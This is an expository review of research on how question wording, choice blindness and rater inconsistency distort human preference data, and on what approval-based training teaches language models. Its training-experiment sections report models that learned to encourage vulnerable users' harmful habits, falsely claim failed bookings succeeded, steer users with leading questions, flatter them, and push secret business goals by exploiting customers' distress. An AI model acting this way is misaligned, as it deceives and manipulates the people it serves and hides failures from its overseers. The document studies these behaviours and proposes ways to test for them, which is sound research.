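Suppose the destination is six moves away. One driver makes three moves directly away from it and picks up a coin, for a partial return of −2. Another makes three moves straight towards it, for −3. The first driver is ahead on points but is now nine moves from the destination and can finish with 39 at best, a regret of 5. The second can still finish with 44, the highest score possible from the start, and so has a regret of 0.

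To test wording alone, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

| Question | What it was meant to bring out |
|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Nothing in particular (the control) |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret |

The question about immediate outcomes moved people's choices towards partial return, compared with the control. The effect was small but statistically significant (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved choices slightly towards regret, but the difference could easily have been chance.

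Each group had only nine people, and the significance test compared labels rather than people. One person's labels tend to resemble each other, so a couple of unusual participants could account for much of the difference. The result is reasonable evidence that wording can matter in such a task, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place on the grid, which separates good decisions from good luck. Each group of ten people answered one of three questions, including a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues meant it to make people weigh the points scored during the drive together with the prospects at its end, luck included. It moved choices that way, but not significantly, and it significantly moved them towards regret, which was not its target. Because the experiment made several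 comparisons, one unexpected result at the 5 percent level may be chance. If it is real, even specialists who design a question to steer people in a known direction can't reliably predict its effect, and an engineer who quickly rewrites a labeling form should expect to do worse.

What people saw and learned beforehand had clearer effects than the question. In another experiment, about 40 people per group compared drives. One group saw each drive's partial return on the screen, and another saw its regret. Their choices moved towards whichever number they saw (p < 0.01), although nobody told them to use it. Training ten people per group to calculate one of the quantities also moved their choices towards that quantity. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate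 regret and then learning a new game exhausted people, who also reported more trouble focusing.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This is convincing in the game, because the researchers set the points and taught them to everyone. A person who switches from judging points to judging decisions still knows that a coin is worth 1. The reworded questions didn't favour either drive in advance and generally helped the algorithm learn to play well. Telling people which consideration to judge by can simply be good instruction.

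The claim is much harder to apply to a labeler deciding which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder, because nobody has taught the labeler a points table for kindness. If the labeler works out what kindness requires while reading, a question about "immediate outcomes" may shape the preference itself, and researchers have no hidden reward function to check it against.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that developers may want people to answer by a rule that makes the algorithm simpler, even if a different rule describes people better. Without any steering, people in their experiments followed regret fairly closely. Wording questions to move them towards partial return makes their answers easier to learn from but less like their own way of judging. Developers who do this should at least record it, because otherwise anyone who later uses the data will read the answers as what people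 naturally preferred.

The experiments concern sequences of actions, whereas most RLHF for language models compares single replies. The competing assumptions largely coincide for single replies, so these wordings would make less difference there. The problem will grow as developers ask people to compare long sequences of work by AI agents. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite findings that labelers often change their answers when they believe an AI system will learn from those answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Telling people what their answers are for can therefore influence them too.

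### Defending a choice one did not make

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that somebody has swapped one's stated choice for another. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly replaced the chosen face with the other one. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

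Wu tried this on preference comparisons. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the reply the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

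In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant had chosen a reply about how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The swapped reply said Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon "and the sun". The participant praised the swapped reply as specific and accurate.

The 91 percent figure overstates how pliable people were. Only 42 of the 200 written reasons, or 21 percent, drew on the swapped text. Another 69 fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they partly remembered it. A further 71 were too vague to place, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine who had never objected to one described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. AI models did the first sorting of the written reasons, and Wu reports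 a manual check of the results.

The swap came after the choice, so the experiment shows how weakly people were committed to their answers, not that a leading question produced them. The 91 percent figure is also not an error rate for training data, because a labeling platform records the choice when the labeler clicks, and normally nobody reverses it afterwards.

Follow-up questions that restate an earlier answer are closer to what Wu tested. Suppose an assistant asks, "You preferred the cheaper design. What did you like about it?" when the user had preferred the other one. A busy user may well sincerely defend the wrong design, and the assistant then has a written justification for it. Wu cites earlier research in which a swap affected people's later choices between faces and even shifted their voting intentions. Showing the original options and the recorded choice next to the follow-up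 question seems an easy precaution. Wu's page showed only one reply, so we can't tell from the experiment how well the precaution would work.

Wu also tested fifteen AI models as judges. After a model had chosen a reply and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent. Most models' earlier reasoning was still in their context. When Wu had the models choose without explaining, four accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

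Open pressure changed the models' choices far more often than misreporting did. Wu correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, said that the other was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. Switching isn't always a mistake when two replies are close, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the best of late 2026. But developers who replace labelers with AI judges have to keep opinions out of the questions they ask.

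### What wrong answers do to a reward model

If wording or inattention corrupts some answers, the damage depends on how many and which ones. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset, reversed some of the labels at random and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured the *reward margin*, which is how much higher, on average, a model scores the reply people preferred. Reversing 16.3 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, while it took 32.6 percent to halve the larger model's.

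The formula for turning scores into choices helps to explain this. If people prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, a model that fits them exactly gives A a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. When 16.3 percent of labels are reversed at random, A wins

0.9 × 0.837 + 0.1 × 0.163 ≈ 0.77

of the recorded comparisons, and the lead falls to about 1.2. A is still ahead. Random reversals below 50 percent shrink every lead in this way without changing the order, so a test that asks only which reply scores higher barely registers them.

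That is roughly what Wu found in the smaller model. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered its accuracy at picking the preferred reply by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. Developers who watch only accuracy would probably see nothing wrong. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. At 50 percent, where the labels contain no information, the improvement vanished. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

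When Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the narrowest margins, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30 percent with the widest margins left it largely intact. People have the weakest opinions about close pairs, so wording presumably influences those answers most. Many active-learning rules select these same pairs, so a system that follows such a rule concentrates its questions where careless wording does the most harm. This is one argument for the algorithms that prefer easier questions.

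These experiments show that systematic errors on close questions deserve more concern than the same number of scattered errors. A leading phrase in a template is a likely source of systematic errors because it pushes every labeler the same way. However, the experiments introduced errors directly, so the 91 percent from the swapping experiment and the 16.3 percent here do not together show that preference data are worthless.

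### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can test whether people are consistent without tricking them, by comparing each person's answers to a question they answered more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets: PRISM, in which people rated replies in conversations with AI models, and PluriHarms, Li and colleagues' collection of harm ratings by 100 people. They used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale.

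By that standard, 20 percent of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were, and a careful rater should score such prompts differently. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 71 percent of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart.

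In one extreme case, a person rated the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a second person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in drier technical language. The second rater may have taken the drier version for an ordinary engineering question. If so, a filter trained on such ratings could learn to let dangerous requests through when the user sounds professional.

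Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, since a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four looked like misreadings, and one like a real opinion that had not yet settled. The non-attitudes make up 57 percent of these inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The sorting also relies on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably care about.

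The remedy should depend on the cause. If people have no view about greetings, developers should stop asking them to rate greetings. If people waver between "balanced" and "evasive", developers should specify which quality to judge, or ask about each separately.

#### Who disappears when inconsistent raters do

In PluriHarms, people who were more consistent than the median rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. Inconsistency therefore would not average out if more people answered.

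The filtered verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 will look consistent however carelessly they read, because their scores can't differ by much. Removing inconsistent raters may then remove people with moderate views and keep those with strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by selecting raters for those traits.

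Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the prompt. They accept that statisticians could build a richer model of the noise, but argue that no model can recover an opinion from someone who has none.

#### Whether any stated preference is real

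Ghafouri and colleagues think it goes too far to conclude from this evidence that people have no real preferences and that every answer is a product of its question. They place answers on a spectrum, from those that carry no information about the person's values to those that carry a great deal. They say a real preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with the person's related opinions. Preferences in many ordinary comparisons, where one reply is plainly better, probably meet this standard.

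They also see value in answers that are only partly consistent across contexts. Someone who chooses A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and training a model on that preference can be defensible. A developer needs to know whether the variation comes from considerations the person cares about or from things the model should ignore, such as which reply came first.

This reply seems sound, and developers can act on it by repeating a small share of questions, varying the wording and order of others, and checking which answers hold up. But consistency is a limited test. One labeler may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both will look reliable. A leading phrase that appears in every version of a question will also produce steady answers, and developers can detect its effect only by testing a version without it.

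### Chatbots that ask leading questions

An AI system that writes its own questions can react to each answer, unlike a printed survey. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues (2024) tested what this adds to the effect of a leading question.

In one experiment, 200 people watched a silent security video of a shop robbery. A control group of 50 answered no questions before the memory test. The other three groups of 50 answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false premise. One was about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. One group answered on a survey form, another answered a scripted chatbot, and the third answered a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer.

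The researchers had told this chatbot to confirm and elaborate on answers that agreed with the false details. When one participant accepted the premise of the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

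People then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details they reported remembering.

| Group | Right away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the immediate test, the misleading questions alone doubled the rate of false memories, from 10.8 to 21.6 percent. Asking them in a chat window didn't significantly change the rate, but adding the chatbot's comments did. A week later, only the people who had talked to the commenting chatbot were still significantly more confident in their false memories than the control group. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group.

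Repetition may be part of the explanation, because people who talked to the commenting chatbot encountered each false detail in the question and again in the reply. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* reports two large experiments in which repeating false information generally made witnesses more likely to accept it, but hearing it from more people had no effect.

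The control group heard no misleading questions, yet its false memories nearly doubled within a week. Its members had met the false details in the first memory test, where they were asked, for example, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. That test may have created some of the memories it was meant to measure, although ordinary forgetting could also have led people to guess more. Developers who repeat questions to check for consistency could have the same problem.

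The experiment by Chan and colleagues identifies two habits to avoid: building an unverified fact into a question, and telling people their answer was right without independent evidence. Their chatbot was built to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would do so. But a model that has learned to agree with its users could develop the second habit without any bad intention. That habit would be particularly harmful when an AI system interviews people about a fault it may have caused, because their recollections may be the main evidence against it.

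In a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers had 180 people read an article and then either do nothing more, read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, or discuss it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this increase was too small to rule out chance. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot also recalled fewer of the article's real points. Because the chatbot slipped false statements into a discussion, the result is more about the influence of conversation than of questions. Each group had 36 people, and they were tested straight afterwards, so the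 study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

### Neutral questions from a machine

Questions can also protect a memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had 90 adults act as witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third answered brief questions from a person, a third answered similar questions from a chatbot, and the rest answered none. The questions followed British police guidance for taking a first account.

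In a full interview a week later, people who had talked to the chatbot correctly recalled an average of 57 of 111 details, compared with 52 for those who had talked to a person and 38 for those who had answered no early questions. The people who recalled more did not make significantly more errors. Witnesses would therefore have remembered less if the system had avoided questioning them for fear of contaminating their memories.

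Researchers who study interviews with children have ranked types of question by how suggestive they are. The scale in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) begins with open invitations, such as "Tell me everything that happened", followed by invitations to say more about something the child has mentioned, and then specific questions about who, when or where. Questions that offer options, such as "Was it day or night?", carry a greater risk that the child will guess. The scale ends with suggestive questions, such as "He hit you, didn't he?", which interviewers should avoid altogether.

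Sun and colleagues showed a video to 78 children aged six to eight. Untrained adults interviewed some of them, and a researcher asked the others questions written by ChatGPT. The adults and ChatGPT used recommended question types about equally often. Children gave less false information in total when answering ChatGPT's questions, but the amount per question was no different, so the advantage seems to have come from asking fewer questions.

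Trained interviewers were a harder comparison for language models. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, the models built rapport well, and children gave more detailed answers. *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing*, a summary by the European crime-prevention institute HEUNI, adds that when the interviewers wrote their own memory questions, the models used fewer open prompts than trained people. The models' questions often drew out correct details efficiently but also led to more errors about central parts of the event.

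Researchers already use chatbots to interview adults in large numbers. For *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot conduct 1,058 interviews with Americans about the economic effects of AI. They were studying how to analyse the transcripts and did not test whether the chatbot was a good interviewer, so the number of interviews is not evidence that its questions were neutral.

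People may not be sceptical enough of a machine's questions. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, 17 people with interviewing experience discussed follow-up questions written by GPT-4o. One thought that an interviewee would have more reason to ignore a mistaken remark from a machine than from a person. But the participant who came to remember a tattoo did so after a machine that claimed to have police records contradicted their correct answer.

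The children's scale is a reason for caution about the menus that AI assistants now use for clarifying questions, since a menu offers options before the user has described what they want. Adults choosing a database are much less suggestible than six-year-olds recalling a possible assault. If they already understand the choice, the effort a menu saves is probably worth the small risk of steering them. When the user's aims are still unclear, an assistant could ask an open question first and offer a menu only if the reply leaves real alternatives.

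## Training experiments and incidents: what models learn when approval is the reward

In the formal models, an agent rewarded for people's approval can gain more reward by influencing those people. Language models don't calculate optimal policies, so training might never lead them to the strategies the theorems describe. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on users' ratings. Within a few rounds, the models learned to influence users in ways that earned higher ratings.

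### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, then repeated the process.

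| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a habit such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
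| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Parts of the set-up were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action enjoyed it. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach models these strategies, but not how often this happens in real products.

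### Finding the vulnerable two percent

Many people who want to stop gambling would disapprove of a chatbot that encouraged them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who didn't. Background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. Telling the groups apart earns the most reward, because a model that treats everyone alike can please only one of them.

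The model learned the harmful behaviour even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant with equal numbers of each group, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the behaviour even faster. In another, both groups started with identical notes and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent with the rest.

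That last variant is relevant to questions because a user's reply to an early question may reveal how the user can be influenced. "Do you usually trust your own judgement?" might sound caring while helping the model sort users by how they can be influenced. Williams and colleagues measured the harm that followed, but not whether the model had learned to ask questions for this purpose.

Paid labelers are partly protected from targeting because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. They lose some of that protection when they chat with the model themselves, as the workers in Bai and colleagues' study did.

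### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but even at 75 percent of the mix, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), so the models looked safer than they were. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on these tests, which included no users with the traits that triggered its bad behaviour.

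The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, most conversations that passed the filter were borderline at worst, yet the model could still learn openly harmful behaviour from them.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge let much of this through, although it had been instructed that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deception.

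Some of this steering took the form of questions. Williams and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The question contains no false claim, and a judge could easily mistake it for concern. In other conversations, the assistant ignored the error and asked for more details, as if the booking were still going ahead. Training on approval therefore produced questions that served the system rather than the user, though the researchers didn't analyse them separately from statements.

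### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

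OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

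Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked the answer, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them.

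The incident is good evidence that real users' ratings can push a deployed model towards flattery, but it doesn't show how much those ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account describes what the model told people and doesn't cover what it asked them.

### Training on real users' reactions

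An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of approval better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's assistant would react to a reply with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

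| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | (baseline) | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over to people who hadn't finished.

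Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. In one comparison, where the user was having a bad day, the baseline model ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring reply offered a list of resources.

The study by Han and colleagues is a rare measurement of how approval training changes a model's questions. It found that the model asked fewer, probably because a question delays the farewell that earns a heart reaction. Rewarding continued conversation could have the opposite effect, as companion apps that try to keep users from leaving suggest. The study counted closing questions, many of them general offers of help, and didn't assess whether the remaining ones were leading.

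Meta has also trained for engagement directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement. With the exception, version 12, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, but one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 percent. The team now treats such disagreement as a warning. This wouldn't help against manipulation that people enjoy, because both reward models could score it highly.

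*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people enjoy some harmful conversations. The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They did so less often than average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but still more often than average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

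The researchers also tested a preference model of the kind used to train Claude. They gave it up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and selected the one it scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. So training on a broader standard than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seems to avoid most of their bias, though it doesn't teach the model to resist such requests. Users rated whole conversations, so we can't tell from the ratings which reply or question pleased them.

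### Current models with a hidden goal

Newer models can still exploit what people tell them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

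Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Across the nine open models, the share of replies pushing the goal option rose from 13.9 percent with no goal to 54.1 percent with one. It reached 69.3 percent when the model was promised 100 points for success and told to consider the customer's beliefs, wants and fears. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any instructions, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way.

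These models were following instructions rather than habits learned from approval, but the result shows that many current models already have the skills that careless approval training could reinforce. Users' ratings may not reveal the problem. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet the participants still rated those advisers as helpful.

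### What researchers have measured about questions

Most of this evidence concerns flattering or deceptive statements. Studies of questions have usually measured whether a model asks enough of them and whether they are useful. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gave models an average score of 24.2 percent for asking clarifying questions when they should. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5, scored between 62 and 81 percent. A model could score well on this measure even if its questions were leading.

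Training can make questions much more informative. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) fixed the number of questions a model asked a patient user. After training, the model recovered 78.2 percent of unstated intentions, up from 27.7 percent. When the trained models could decide how much to ask, they asked too little.

*AURA* (2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. It describes a survey system that uses reinforcement learning to choose among types of follow-up, such as asking for elaboration or validating what the person has said. The system learned to use validation more because it increased engagement. Its use of minimal prompts to continue also rose, from 0.4 percent to between 6 and 10 percent. Reward therefore changed how the system questioned people, though not necessarily how they answered. Chan and colleagues' chatbot, which praised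 witnesses for false memories, shows why validation could be risky.

None of these experiments trained a model on approval and then tested whether its questions had become leading or selective.

### From pleasing statements to leading questions

Suppose a programming assistant can either patch a fault quickly or rewrite the faulty part. The rewrite is better but often goes wrong. The patch will fail next week, after the user has rated the session. The assistant could ask, "Do you want a quick patch, or a slower rewrite that removes the cause?" Or it could ask a leading question, "Shall I just patch this so you can get back to work?" Training favours the leading question only if several conditions hold.

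The answers have to differ in what they earn. Here they do, because users who choose the patch go away happy.

The wording must also change some people's answers, and experiments show that it can. Even a small effect matters if training repeats it across millions of conversations.

Training then has to credit the question for a rating that comes later. Nie and colleagues optimised single replies to fixed conversations, which would reward a question only if it scored well itself. Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour with conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not significantly increase. Better methods for training agents on long tasks would strengthen the link between a question and a later rating.

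The model must sometimes ask the leading question by chance, or training has nothing to reinforce. After that, a small advantage can grow quickly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this process for agreement, from a bias in people's comparisons to a biased reward and then to a model that agrees more often. The same arithmetic applies to questions. If a leading wording earns d more reward than a neutral one, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, full optimisation changes the odds of using it as follows:

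new odds = old odds × e^(d/β).

Suppose the model initially uses the leading wording 5 percent of the time, and that wording earns half a point more reward, which means that people would prefer it in about 62 percent of comparisons. After training, the model uses it 89 percent of the time with β = 0.1, but only 12.5 percent of the time with β = 0.5.

The rest of the reward might not cancel the advantage. A judge that looks for lies would probably accept "Shall I just patch this?", much as GPT-4o-mini accepted many of the booking assistant's nudges.

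Finally, asking has to earn more reward than not asking. The assistant could apply the patch without asking, and Han and colleagues' models did come to ask fewer questions. Leading questions are more likely when the system can't proceed without an answer, such as when it needs permission.

Selective questioning needs most of the same conditions, but no slanted wording. The assistant could ask about the colour of a button and the name of a file, where any answer is easy to satisfy, and never ask whether the user wants the cause removed. Each question would be fair, so the pattern would show up only if someone compared the questions the assistant asked across many sessions with those it could have asked.

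Most of these conditions seem easy to meet. It is less clear whether training assigns credit to the question and whether silence is the easier way to win approval. Both depend on the product, so results from one assistant may not apply to another.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one copy for users' approval at the end of the session and another for how well the result matched what the user wanted. To measure that match, they would give participants written goals beforehand, much as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the points in their driving game. Some participants should have no settled preference, because they are probably the easiest to steer. Researchers could compare these participants' answers only between groups, because there would be no correct answer to check.

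Swapping the rewards would be the most informative step. In half of the training runs, the patch would lead to easy approval, and in the other half the rewrite would. If the model's questions favoured whichever option led to easy approval, the reward would be the cause. If they favoured the same option in both halves, that would point to a habit the model already had.

Counting suspicious phrases would not be enough, because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Jiang et al., 2026), a study with 10,101 participants, found that a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded. The researchers should give two groups of new people the same information, show one group the trained model's questions and the other neutral versions, and compare their answers. Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent with the usual statistical standards would take roughly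 390 people per group.

They would also need to record how often each model asked anything, which topics it skipped, and whether it questioned anxious or trusting users differently. To detect selective asking, they could compare the model's questions with a random sample from a list of relevant ones, and check whether it skipped informative questions whose likely answers would reduce its approval.

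Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to harmful advice. An experiment in which real users chose between two holiday itineraries or two web page layouts would remove most of the ethical problems, and researchers could tell participants afterwards what it had tested.

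## Clinical studies and surveys of people who judge harmful material

A fair question that brings a useful answer can still harm the person who answers it. Psychologists have begun to measure how often this happens to people who judge violent, abusive or hateful material for a living. Most have studied content moderators rather than labelers, but the two jobs are similar. In both, a person looks at an item, decides which category it belongs in and goes on to the next, usually with no way to help anyone who appears in it. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) cites daily quotas of 100 to 1,000 items. On one platform, moderators had to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each.

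Psychiatrists accept that looking at such material can be traumatic in itself. To be diagnosed with *post-traumatic stress disorder* (PTSD), a person must have encountered actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and must then have symptoms such as unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. Under the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, what people see on screens counts only if they see it for work, so a labeler who repeatedly reviews footage of killings can qualify.

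### Moderators in four countries

The most detailed clinical evidence comes from *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a paper by psychologists at the University of Washington. Microsoft paid for the research but, they state, had no part in designing it or analysing the data.

They first surveyed 166 moderators reached through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The average participant was 28 years old and spent three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material. About two-thirds handled material showing the abuse of children. On average, they reported 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

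The moderators filled in standard questionnaires, each with a *cut-off*, a score at which a clinician would probably diagnose the disorder. Twenty-six percent reached the cut-off for PTSD (27.5 on a scale of 0 to 80), and 48.5 percent reached the cut-off for depression (10 on a scale of 0 to 27). Sixty-nine percent had moderate or severe bodily complaints, such as headaches and stomach trouble. The average PTSD score was only 14, so most moderators were well below the cut-off.

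Gauthier and colleagues also found that 43 of the 90 moderators who reported a qualifying trauma at some time in their lives scored above the cut-off for PTSD. That is 48 percent of this subgroup, not of the whole group. The trauma need not have happened at work, so some of the 43 may have been reacting to an accident or assault in their own lives.

A cut-off that works in one country may also misclassify people in another. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that checked such questionnaires in related occupations and found serious gaps in the regions where much of this work takes place. The 26 percent is good evidence that many of these moderators had serious symptoms, but it isn't a count of people with a disorder.

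For comparison, Gauthier and colleagues cite general-population rates of 0.2 to 8.4 percent for PTSD and 2.2 to 10.4 percent for depression. Those rates come from surveys that apply diagnostic criteria, which are usually harder to meet than a questionnaire's cut-off. The second half of their study shows how much the results of the two methods can differ.

### Interviews in Seattle

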